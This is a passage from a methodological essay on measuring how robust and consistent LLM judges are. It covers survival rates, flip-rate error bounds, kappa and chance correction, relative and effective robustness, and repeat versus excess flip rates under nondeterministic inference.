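A judge that is right on 70% of clean items can't score above 70% on strict robustness, even if corruption never changes its verdicts. A judge that is right on 84% of clean items but loses a sixth of those correct verdicts to typos would also score 70%. The score alone doesn't show whether a judge needs to be more accurate or less sensitive to corruption. Strict robustness will also fall on any harder test set. GPT-4o-mini's strict robustness to order was 61.0% on the benchmark built by Li and colleagues but 35.7% on JudgeBench, a set of 350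 difficult pairs with objectively correct verdicts.

This is a fair objection to reporting strict robustness on its own. The remedy is to split it into two factors:

$$a = (a + b) \times \frac{a}{a + b}$$

The first factor is accuracy on clean inputs. The second is the *survival rate*, the share of correct clean verdicts that survive the corruption. Of the two judges above, one has 70% clean accuracy and a 100% survival rate, and the other has 84% and 83%.

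An order swap needs a small adjustment, because neither order is the clean one. In the benchmark built by Li and colleagues, the original order always puts the correct answer first. If GPT-4o-mini simply favoured the first position, all of its flips would be in cell $b$ and its survival rate would be 76%. If it favoured the second position, they would all be in $c$ and the survival rate would be 100%. A version that treats the orders equally takes every correct verdict, in either order, and asks how often the verdict in the other order is correct too:

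$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

This gives 86% for GPT-4o-mini and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy is 71%, so it falls short on both factors, more so on accuracy.

The survival rate can also mislead, because it is calculated on a different set of items for each judge. Suppose one judge gets only the 500 easiest questions out of a thousand right and keeps all 500 verdicts after the typos, while another gets 900 right and keeps 855. The survival rates are 100% and 95%, but the second judge's rate includes 400 harder questions that the first got wrong even without typos. Comparing the judges only on questions that both got right at the start removes the first judge's advantage. Strict robustness is still the better number for choosing which judge to use, since what matters then is how many verdicts will be right whether or not the text has typos.

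### What a flip proves without a correct answer

All of this requires $y$, which often nobody has. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked what can be learned about a model whose individual decisions no human can check. Their method relies on relations between inputs. If we know that two inputs must have the same correct answer, and the model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. We don't need to know the correct answer to detect this, but we usually don't find out which answer was wrong.

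Fluri and colleagues' main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. They tested 200,000 such positions and compared the program's evaluations of the original and transformed boards, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Consistency checks can also test relations other than equality, such as that committing more crimes should not make a suspect more likely to get bail. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to make bail decisions, sometimes violated this relation.

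The method is described as favouring soundness over completeness, meaning that every violation is a real error but many errors cause no violation. The number of violations found also depends on the search method. A search designed to find inconsistent chess positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The same reasoning turns a flip rate into a minimum error rate. Each flipped item contains at least one wrong verdict out of two, so the error rate averaged over clean and corrupted inputs must be at least half the flip rate. For two-way verdicts, the four cells give the exact relation:

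$$\text{mean error} = \frac{(c + d) + (b + d)}{2} = d + \frac{b + c}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{F_T}{2}$$

The inequality also holds with more options, since a flip between two different wrong verdicts counts as two errors. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate under the order swap is 19.1%, so its mean error must be at least 9.55%. Its actual mean error was 29.45%, about three times as high. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum is 1.55% and the actual figure is 3.15%. The difference is always $d$, the rate of stable errors. A judge that never flips has a minimum of zero, so it could be right every time or wrong every time.

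Testing more corruptions can raise the minimum number of verdicts known to be wrong. If a judge sees six versions of the Everest question and picks the 70-degree answer four times and the 100-degree answer twice, at least two of its six verdicts are wrong. If the majority answer is the incorrect one, four are wrong, but without $y$ only two errors are certain.

The argument assumes that a single correct verdict exists. If two answers are equally good and the judge isn't allowed to declare a tie, a flip after their order is swapped may only mean that the judge had to pick one.

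### Can consistency stand in for accuracy?

A minimum that is three times too low isn't much use for estimating accuracy, but consistency might still be a good guide in practice if the judges that flip less also tend to make fewer mistakes overall. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that it is. Their test suite, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, making 30 verdicts, and may call a tie. Sage needs no human labels and produces two scores:

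- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the two orders give different verdicts, so it is a flip rate under order swaps.
- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first needs at least one change even if it ignores order completely.

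Feng and colleagues point out that the second score is also a minimum number of errors, because a fully correct set of verdicts would fit a ranking. In practice it adds little to the flip rate. On the harder half of Sage, where one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25.0% of pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question. Each of these pairs requires at least one change, and the second score was 4.08, so contradictions between different pairs added only about a third of a change per question. Including them raises the minimum error rate from 12.5% to 13.6%.

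The stronger evidence for Sage is that its consistency scores correlate with accuracy. Feng and colleagues ranked thirteen judges by consistency score and by error rate on labelled benchmarks, then measured how well the rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match. For intra-pair instability, the correlation was 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench2, which supplied many of Sage's questions. It was 0.80 with error rates on the part of LLMBar that pairs good answers with bad ones written to look appealing. The LLMBar result is more convincing because its items were different from Sage's, so the same flips could not count as both inconsistency and error.

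This is good evidence that consistency can rank a mixed group of judges when no labels are available, but consistency doesn't give the error rate of any single judge. Li and colleagues tested seven judges, and ranking them by consistency under the order swap and by mean error gives a correlation of about 0.95, partly because each flip is itself an error. Yet half the flip rate understates GPT-4o-mini's error by a factor of three, and two judges with identical consistency have error rates of 6.25% and 8.85%. GPT-4o is also more consistent than Llama-3.3-70B but makes slightly more mistakes.

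The correlation also tends to weaken among judges of similar quality, which are usually the ones an evaluator has to choose between. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) compared the consistency of models as judges with their Elo scores, ratings based on people's votes for the models' own answers. Over all the judges the correlation was 0.91. Within the weak, middling and strong groups it was 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12, so among the strongest models consistency had almost no relation to the rating. (Elo measures how much people like a model's answers, which isn't the same as how well it judges, so some of the mismatch may come from that.)

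The more consistent of two judges can agree less with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models graded each response three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same grade every time for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but Qwen's grades were closer to those of human raters. On mathematics, Llama's grades had almost no correlation with the human grades (0.03, against 0.51 for Qwen). The models graded identical text in each run, which is an easier test of consistency than corrupted text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, found that high repeatability often occurred alongside severe position bias.

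Feng and colleagues reasonably respond to comparisons with human raters by pointing out that people are inconsistent too. On the harder half of Sage, graduate-level annotators had an intra-pair instability of 33%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the 33% measures disagreement between people, while a model's score measures inconsistency within a single model. Human labels may well be noisy on such close comparisons, but this result doesn't show that people are less consistent than the models.

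A correlation across judges is even weaker evidence of what happens when someone makes a particular judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its own marking criteria for each question, and then apply them to every pair, reduced intra-pair instability by 16.1%. When a flip disappears, the judge gives either two correct verdicts or two wrong ones. For example, a judge that flips on 20% of items and makes stable errors on another 10% has a mean error of 20%. If a new prompt stops all the flips and half of those items settle on the wrong answer, consistency rises from 80% to 100% but the mean error is still 20%. The marking criteria may also have improved accuracy, but checking that requires labels.

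Estimating mean error takes few labels, at least for two-way verdicts. Every flipped item has exactly one right verdict and one wrong one, so its contribution to mean error is already known, and the evaluator only needs to label items whose verdicts did not change. In the test with 970 unchanged verdicts out of a thousand, suppose the evaluator checks a random 200 of them and finds 16 wrong. Stable errors then make up about 7.8% of all items, and adding half of the 3% flip rate gives a mean error of about 9.3%. From the flip rate alone, the evaluator could conclude only that mean error was at least 1.5%.

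## How much agreement would accuracy and chance produce on their own?

A judge that is right about nearly every item, with and without typos, must return mostly the same verdicts both times, so its high agreement adds little information beyond its accuracy. A judge that calls almost everything "safe" will also agree with itself most of the time, even if it picks its verdicts at random. An evaluator can calculate how much agreement accuracy or chance would produce and see how far the observed agreement exceeds it.

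### The range that accuracy allows

Take a judge that chooses between two answers and is right on 90% of clean items and 80% of corrupted ones. If every item it gets wrong on the clean text is also wrong on the corrupted text, only 10% of verdicts differ, so agreement is 90%. If the two sets of mistakes never overlap, 10% plus 20% of verdicts differ, and agreement is 70%. No other arrangement falls outside this range. With $p$ for clean accuracy and $q$ for corrupted accuracy:

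$$|p + q - 1| \;\le\; A_T \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

If the judge's mistakes on the corrupted text are independent of its mistakes on the clean text, it is right both times on $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of items and wrong both times on $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$, which gives 74% agreement.

Say the evaluator observes 86%. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that social scientists devised for comparing two raters, measures how far this exceeds the 74%:

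$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the 12 points of agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the 26 points between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance. This judge could not have reached 1, because its accuracies limit agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.62.

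A higher kappa is not necessarily an improvement, because when the two accuracies are fixed, it means only that more of the judge's mistakes fall on the same items. If $d$ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong both times, agreement equals $p + q - 1 + 2d$, so with $p$ and $q$ fixed, agreement can rise only if these stable errors rise too. When agreement rises from 74% to 86%, stable errors rise from 2% to 8% of items and strict robustness rises from 72% to 78%, while mean error stays at 15%.

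### When one verdict is much more common

An evaluator who doesn't have the correct verdicts can estimate chance agreement from how often each verdict occurs, as is usual when calculating kappa. A judge that randomly labels 94% of messages "safe" will agree with itself on $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 88.7\%$ of them. Someone who saw only that percentage might think the judge is fairly stable.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a metric chance-corrected if random guessing can't score above a known limit that depends only on the number of classes. Accuracy fails this test because the score of a random guesser depends on how common each class is, and raw agreement fails it for the same reason. Kappa passes, but it can look surprisingly low when one verdict dominates. These invented results are for a thousand messages, with the same number of "safe" verdicts before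 and after corruption:

| "Safe" verdicts each time | Changed verdicts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 97% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 940 | 30 | 97% | 88.7% | 0.73 |
| 990 | 20 | 98% | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| 990 | 10 | 99% | 98.0% | 0.49 |

The judge with 990 "safe" verdicts and 20 changes has a kappa of about zero because it never marked the same message "unsafe" twice. That is a serious failing if the judge's job is to catch unsafe messages. But only 2% of the verdicts changed, so a kappa of −0.01 is misleading for someone who wants to know how many messages will get a different verdict. Kappa is also unstable here, since ten fewer changes in a thousand would raise it by about 0.5. This is because kappa is divided by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement, which is only 2 percentage points.

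Reporting how often each verdict survives, separately for "safe" and "unsafe", avoids much of the confusion. If the 30 changes in the second row split evenly between the two directions, 98.4% of "safe" verdicts and 75% of "unsafe" ones survived. The unweighted average of these, 86.7%, is what Opitz calls macro recall, with the clean verdict treated as the correct label. A judge that guesses at random between two verdicts averages 50% on this measure, however often it returns each one.

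### Raw and corrected agreement in 21 judges

How much difference chance correction makes in practice is one of the subjects of *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 the study collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language-model judges and compared them with the labels in three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, who could call a tie. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the third benchmark is JudgeBench, the set of 350 difficult pairs. The agreement here is between judge and label, not between clean and corrupted verdicts, but the correction works the same way. Four of the judges show the pattern, with raw agreement first and kappa second:

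| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 95.6%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 94.3%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 89.2%, 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.41 | 64.5%, 0.29 | 82.9%, 0.62 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa (read as a percentage) averaged about 39 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement among three balanced labels, which is the study's explanation for the MT-Bench gap, is too small to account for it. Chance agreement would be about one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Ties are a more likely cause, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all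 the comparisons.

On RewardBench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is small because most of the judges make few mistakes. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, and the gap equals the judge's error rate. The table roughly matches this.

On RewardBench, kappa can also fail to distinguish between judges. The standard setup puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A". A judge that picks "A" 95% of the time then has 95% observed agreement and 95% chance agreement, so its kappa is zero, as is every other judge's. After the study randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

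Correcting for chance does not reveal a bias that repeats from run to run. The study ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, 0.992. But when it saw every pair in both orders, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without position bias, and 18.9% of verdicts changed with the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable (0.988) but favoured one position 62.5% of the time. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, almost as many as Qwen, but it had little overall preference for either position and was less repeatable (0.888).

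### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to test whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures. They marked each answer right or wrong, calculated chance agreement from the two accuracies, as in the example with 90% and 80%, and called the resulting kappa *error consistency*. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa was 0.33 on average between pairs of people, 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and classifiers probably use different strategies.

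Accuracy probably explains part of that contrast. People were right on about 78% of these pictures and ResNet-50 on only 18%. If the kappas use the same definition of a correct answer as these accuracies, the accuracies would limit kappa to about 0.12, so 0.07 is more than half of the maximum. Pairs of people had no such limit because their accuracies were similar.

The same calculation works when the two observers are one judge with clean and corrupted inputs, but the result means something different. For two separate observers, a kappa of zero is a natural starting point, and anything higher is evidence that they have something in common. One judge already has a great deal in common with itself. For example, a judge might always get the same 80% of items right and toss a coin on the other 20%. Its accuracy is then 90% on both inputs, and its two sets of answers agree on 90% of items, which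 gives a kappa of 0.44. Kappa is well above zero, even though the coin tosses are independent, because some items are easier than others.

The fall in accuracy from clean to corrupted inputs is part of the damage that the evaluator wants to measure. A difference in skill between two observers, by contrast, makes their strategies harder to compare, so it makes sense to correct for it. Marking answers only as right or wrong also loses information, because two different wrong labels for the same photograph count as agreement.

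Two of the invented judges from the discussion of stable errors show how misleading error consistency can be as a robustness score. Judges K and L each keep 97% of their verdicts, but K makes stable errors on 2% of items and L on 37%. K's kappa is 0.56 and L's is 0.94. K is right so often that chance alone would give 93% agreement, so K can beat chance by at most 7 percentage points. Chance agreement is much lower for L, and L's repeated mistakes make up most of the difference between that level and full agreement.

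Geirhos and colleagues warn that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". In their simulations of independent observers, kappa did not correlate with the agreement expected by chance given the observers' accuracy. Among real classifiers, kappa between a classifier and people was unrelated to the classifier's accuracy in two experiments, but it rose with accuracy on silhouettes and fell with accuracy on ordinary photographs.

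### Relative consistency

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) instead keeps the number of right answers fixed and counts all the ways they could be distributed. It does this for contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical questions whose correct answers may differ. For example, one question asks which of two plant genera has more species, and another asks which has fewer. A pair counts as consistent only if both answers are correct. For a clean item and its corrupted copy, this criterion is the same as strict robustness.

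In a small example, a judge sees three items, each in a clean and a corrupted version, and gets four of the six verdicts right. There are 15 ways to choose which four. In 3 of these, the judge gets both verdicts right on two items and both wrong on the third. In the other 12, it gets both right on one item and only one right on each of the others, because there are 3 choices for the first item and $2 \times 2$ choices for the correct verdicts on the other two. If all 15 ways are equally likely, the judge gets both verdicts right on exactly one item with a probability of 80% and on two items with a probability of 20%.

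For $n$ pairs, $a$ right answers and $c$ complete pairs, the general formula is:

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the number of ways to choose the complete pairs, the second is the number of ways to choose the half-right pairs, and the power of two is the number of ways to choose which half of each is right. *Relative consistency* is the probability that an equally accurate model, with its right answers placed at random, would complete no more pairs than the real one did. In the small example, completing two pairs gives 100%. Completing one gives 80%, even though one is the lowest number possible, because ties count in the model's favour. This effect shrinks as the test set grows.

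Johnson and Marasović applied the measure to results that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020. A program for analysing grammar had completed 17.3% of its pairs, and a reading-comprehension model had completed 17.6%. The grammar program was right 55.3% of the time, so random placement would have completed about 31% of its pairs, far more than the program did. Its relative consistency was close to zero. The reading model was right only 40.1% of the time, so random placement would have completed about 16%, slightly less than the model did. Its relative consistency was 97.8%.

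Relative consistency is less useful for choosing a model. In a simulated test with 100 pairs, one model gets 65% of answers right and completes 45 pairs, and another gets 75% right and completes 55. The second is clearly better to use, but its relative consistency is 37%, against 93% for the first. Relative consistency can even rise when a model gets fewer answers right. In a dataset about negation, two versions of a model completed the same share of pairs, 42.86% (84 of 196), but the version with two fewer right answers overall had a relative consistency of 30%, against 17% for the other.

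The measure is also a probability, so it indicates little about the size of an effect. On a set of 844 pairs, three training methods all had a relative consistency of 100%. Yet the share of pairs completed was about 9 points higher than random placement would produce for the simplest method, and only about 6 points higher for the most accurate one.

The formula assumes that every question is equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is not true. This matters for the coin-tossing judge, which completes 85% of pairs on average, while random placement at the same accuracy completes 81%. On a test with a hundred pairs, that difference is usually enough to bring relative consistency close to 100%.

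### Effective robustness

Chance is not the only possible baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a classifier with what other classifiers of the same clean accuracy usually achieve. Most of their main tests used newly collected photographs or neighbouring video frames, not artificially damaged images, but the method works for either. They took 78 classifiers trained in the standard way and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the original ones. *Effective robustness* is the distance above or below that line:

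$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big), \qquad \ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the predicted accuracy for a model with clean accuracy $x$, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. The logarithms stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, and on this scale the results fall close to a straight line.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Effective robustness is measured against a baseline, so suppose that standard models fall from 80% to 64% and from 90% to 80%. The first model then does 11 points better than expected and the second does 4 points worse, although the second is still 1 point more accurate on the new images.

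A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate under the shift. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary one. The study therefore recommends also checking that accuracy under the shift has risen. Few of its 204 classifiers did well on both measures. Most of those that scored above the line on new photographs had been trained on far more data, and even they gained only about 1 to 2 points.

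A model with an effective robustness of zero is typical of the models used to fit the line, so using a different set of models can change the result. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits its line to models trained from scratch and uses a different set in each experiment, so a 2-point gain in one experiment is not directly comparable with a 2-point gain in another.

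Comparing models with different training data causes a further problem. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training source. Models do worse on an unfamiliar clean test, so the line predicts too low an accuracy for them on the shifted images, and their actual accuracy looks impressive. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two clean tests. In a similar comparison on small images, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

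For language-model judges, a fit like this would need the correct verdict for each item and a large group of comparable judges that have all seen the same items. The seven judges that Li and colleagues tested would be too few to estimate the line with much confidence.

### Does robustness come with accuracy?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing that accuracy predicts robustness well enough that there may be little need to measure robustness separately. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from sentiment in film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (no noise or one of two meaningless kinds) and two settings for random sampling. A model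 counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, even if that answer was wrong.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, models were 95% to 97% accurate and robust on 81% to 94% of questions. A random baseline, which raises a model's accuracy to the 24th power, gave only 33% to 54%. The team concluded that robustness comes mainly from mastering a task and that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness.

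Part of the link between accuracy and consistency follows from the metric. A model that is always right must always be consistent, and at 99% accuracy at least 76% of questions must get the same answer all 24 times, because the errors can affect at most 24% of them. The random baseline is too easy to beat because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. The coin-tossing judge is 90% accurate, so its baseline is 8%, but it is consistent on the 80% of questions it always gets right. If that share varied between datasets, its consistency would rise with its accuracy in a straight line. A strong correlation and a large gap above the baseline can therefore both come from differences in difficulty, though this doesn't prove that real models work this way.

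The link between accuracy and robustness is weaker at low accuracy, where a model can be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on each question varies, so a question that the model fails every time counts as perfectly robust. On one set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%).

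The study found that models' mistakes fall on the same questions much more often than they would by chance. This supports the idea that easy questions stay easy when the wording changes. But accuracy is still not a substitute for measuring robustness, especially when comparing models on one task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

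## How many judgements would change without any corruption?

The evaluator who saw 30 of 1,000 verdicts change after adding typos can send the clean questions a second time and count how many verdicts change. If 25 change, the typos probably had little effect. If none change, the typos probably caused all 30 changes.

### Why identical inputs get different verdicts

Language models normally draw each token at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same reply.

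Lowering the temperature makes judges more consistent. Yagubyan sent the same 29 pairs of answers to two judges 50 times at temperature 1. On the average pair, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict. At temperature 0, these shares fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Some of the disagreement at temperature 1 comes from position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

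Some variation remains at temperature zero because computers round numbers. After rounding, $(a + b) + c$ can differ from $a + (b + c)$ in the last digits, so the order of the additions matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to changing server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the rounding. The paper also discusses the common theory that the order varies because parallel processors finish at different times. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and then the rest of the reply can change too.

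Software can prevent this, but it makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports average slowdowns of 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models, and 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. The size of the problem depends on the model and the length of its reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) concludes that models are less sensitive when their token probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and that short answers vary less because they contain fewer tokens. A judge that writes a long explanation before its verdict should therefore vary more than one that replies with a single letter.

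*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often model judges change their verdicts when the input stays the same. Ten models answered the 500 prompts in the Arena-Hard test set, and four judges compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. Each judge made every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not isolate the causes of the disagreement. If the platform sometimes returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again, the true rates are higher. *Jagged Judges* reports a similar range, 2% to 9%, for frontier judges.

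Haiku's low flip rate depends heavily on the items it judged. In a pilot, the same judge compared answers from two closely related Gemini models on 80 of the prompts, and its runs disagreed 2.9% of the time, about 20 times as often as in the later test. The early GPT-4's answers probably made most of the later comparisons lopsided, though Ayyagari also changed the output format between the two tests. A repeat flip rate measured on one test set may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same judge.

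A judge can also change its wording without changing its verdict. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct text in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed the same and in 57% when it changed slightly. The 57% includes some variation that occurs even without a prompt change, so on its own it overstates the effect of changing the prompt.

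### The repeat flip rate and the excess flip rate

The *repeat flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict differs when the judge receives the identical input twice. With $R$ runs per item, an evaluator can use every pair of runs:

$$F_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{number of pairs of runs on item } i \text{ that disagree}}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If ten runs on an item split 8 to 2, then $8 \times 2 = 16$ of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, a pairwise disagreement rate of 36%. Yagubyan's flip rate is the minority share, which here is 20%. Yagubyan takes the average flip rate of about 14% to mean that roughly one in seven verdicts would change in a re-run, but two single runs disagree more often than that. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o-mini's minority share of 13.3% corresponds to a pairwise disagreement rate between 13% and 23%.

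An average repeat flip rate usually comes from a small number of unstable items. In another of Ayyagari's pilots, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 comparisons. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed 32.2% of the time, so the overall rate was 6.4%. Ayyagari recommends reporting both the share of items whose verdict changes between runs and how often runs disagree on those items. The share grows with the number of runs, so it is only comparable between judges that were run the same number of times.

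The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate under corruption minus the repeat flip rate:

$$E = F_T - F_{\text{rep}}$$

If 30 of the thousand verdicts change after typos and 12 change on a repeat without typos, the excess is 1.8%. The same excess can be calculated from CALM's two metrics by subtracting its robustness rate (agreement under corruption) from its consistency rate (agreement on a repeat). CALM reported the two rates separately, and Lukassen and colleagues added the subtraction.

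### What the excess measures on one item

The excess looks like the share of verdicts that the corruption changed, but on an item where the judge wavers it can be far from that. The following derivation does not come from any of these studies. Suppose the judge picks answer A with probability $p$ on the clean input and $q$ on the corrupted one, and picks B otherwise. Assume that every run is an independent draw. A clean run and a corrupted run disagree if one gives A and the other gives B:

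$$F_T = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

Two clean runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Subtracting gives

$$E = p + q - 2pq - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

The factor $(q-p)$ is the effect of the corruption. The factor $(1-2p)$ depends only on the clean input and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0.5. At $p = 0.5$, the judge is equally likely to give either answer on the clean input, and the excess is zero however large the corruption's effect. If the judge always gives the same answer on the clean input, so that $p$ is 0 or 1, the excess equals the size of the change in probability.

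The excess can also be negative. If typos move the judge from choosing A 70% of the time to choosing it 90% of the time, its answers become more consistent and the flip rate falls below the repeat flip rate. If typos on another item move it from 70% to 50%, the two effects cancel in the average.

An evaluator can avoid this by sending the corrupted input twice as well, and subtracting the mean of the two repeat flip rates:

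$$p + q - 2pq - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

This *symmetric excess* is zero only when $p = q$, and it is never negative. (With more than two possible verdicts, it becomes half the sum of the squared changes in probability.) Some examples:

| Clean, $p$ | Corrupted, $q$ | Flip rate | Repeat flip rate (clean) | Excess | Symmetric excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
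| 0.95 | 0.70 | 32% | 9.5% | 22.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 34% | 42% | −8% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The symmetric excess has its own drawback because squaring makes small effects look tiny. A shift of ten percentage points gives an excess of only 1%, so the measure is better for detecting an effect than for describing its size.

Both formulas fail if the runs are not independent. If a repeated request gets a cached reply, the two clean runs agree artificially, so the repeat flip rate is too low and the excess too high. Clean runs sent together may also share a server load that differs from the load when the corrupted runs are sent later. Sending clean, repeated and corrupted requests in random order reduces this second problem.

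### Can the excess overstate a bias?

Lukassen and colleagues write that the excess can slightly understate a bias but never overstate it. In their account, a verdict can change because of the added cue (a fake citation, for example) or by chance. If only two verdicts are possible, a verdict changed by both ends up where it started. For example, if the cue alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes 10%, chance reverses 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so the evaluator sees 26 flips. Subtracting the 10 flips that a repeat would give leaves an excess of 16, which is less than the 20 the cue alone would cause.

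Their argument requires chance to change verdicts as often on the corrupted input as on a clean repeat, and they say so. The second row of the table doesn't meet this condition, because the judge picks A 95% of the time on clean text and 70% on corrupted text, which raises its repeat flip rate from 9.5% to 42%. The excess is 22.5 percentage points, although the judge still prefers A. If bias means a change in which answer the judge prefers, this item has none, and the excess overstates it. If bias means a change in the probability of each verdict, the claim holds, because $|1-2p|$ is at most 1 and so the excess can't exceed the true change (25 points here). Even then it holds only on average, since chance can produce a positive excess in a finite test when the cue has no effect.

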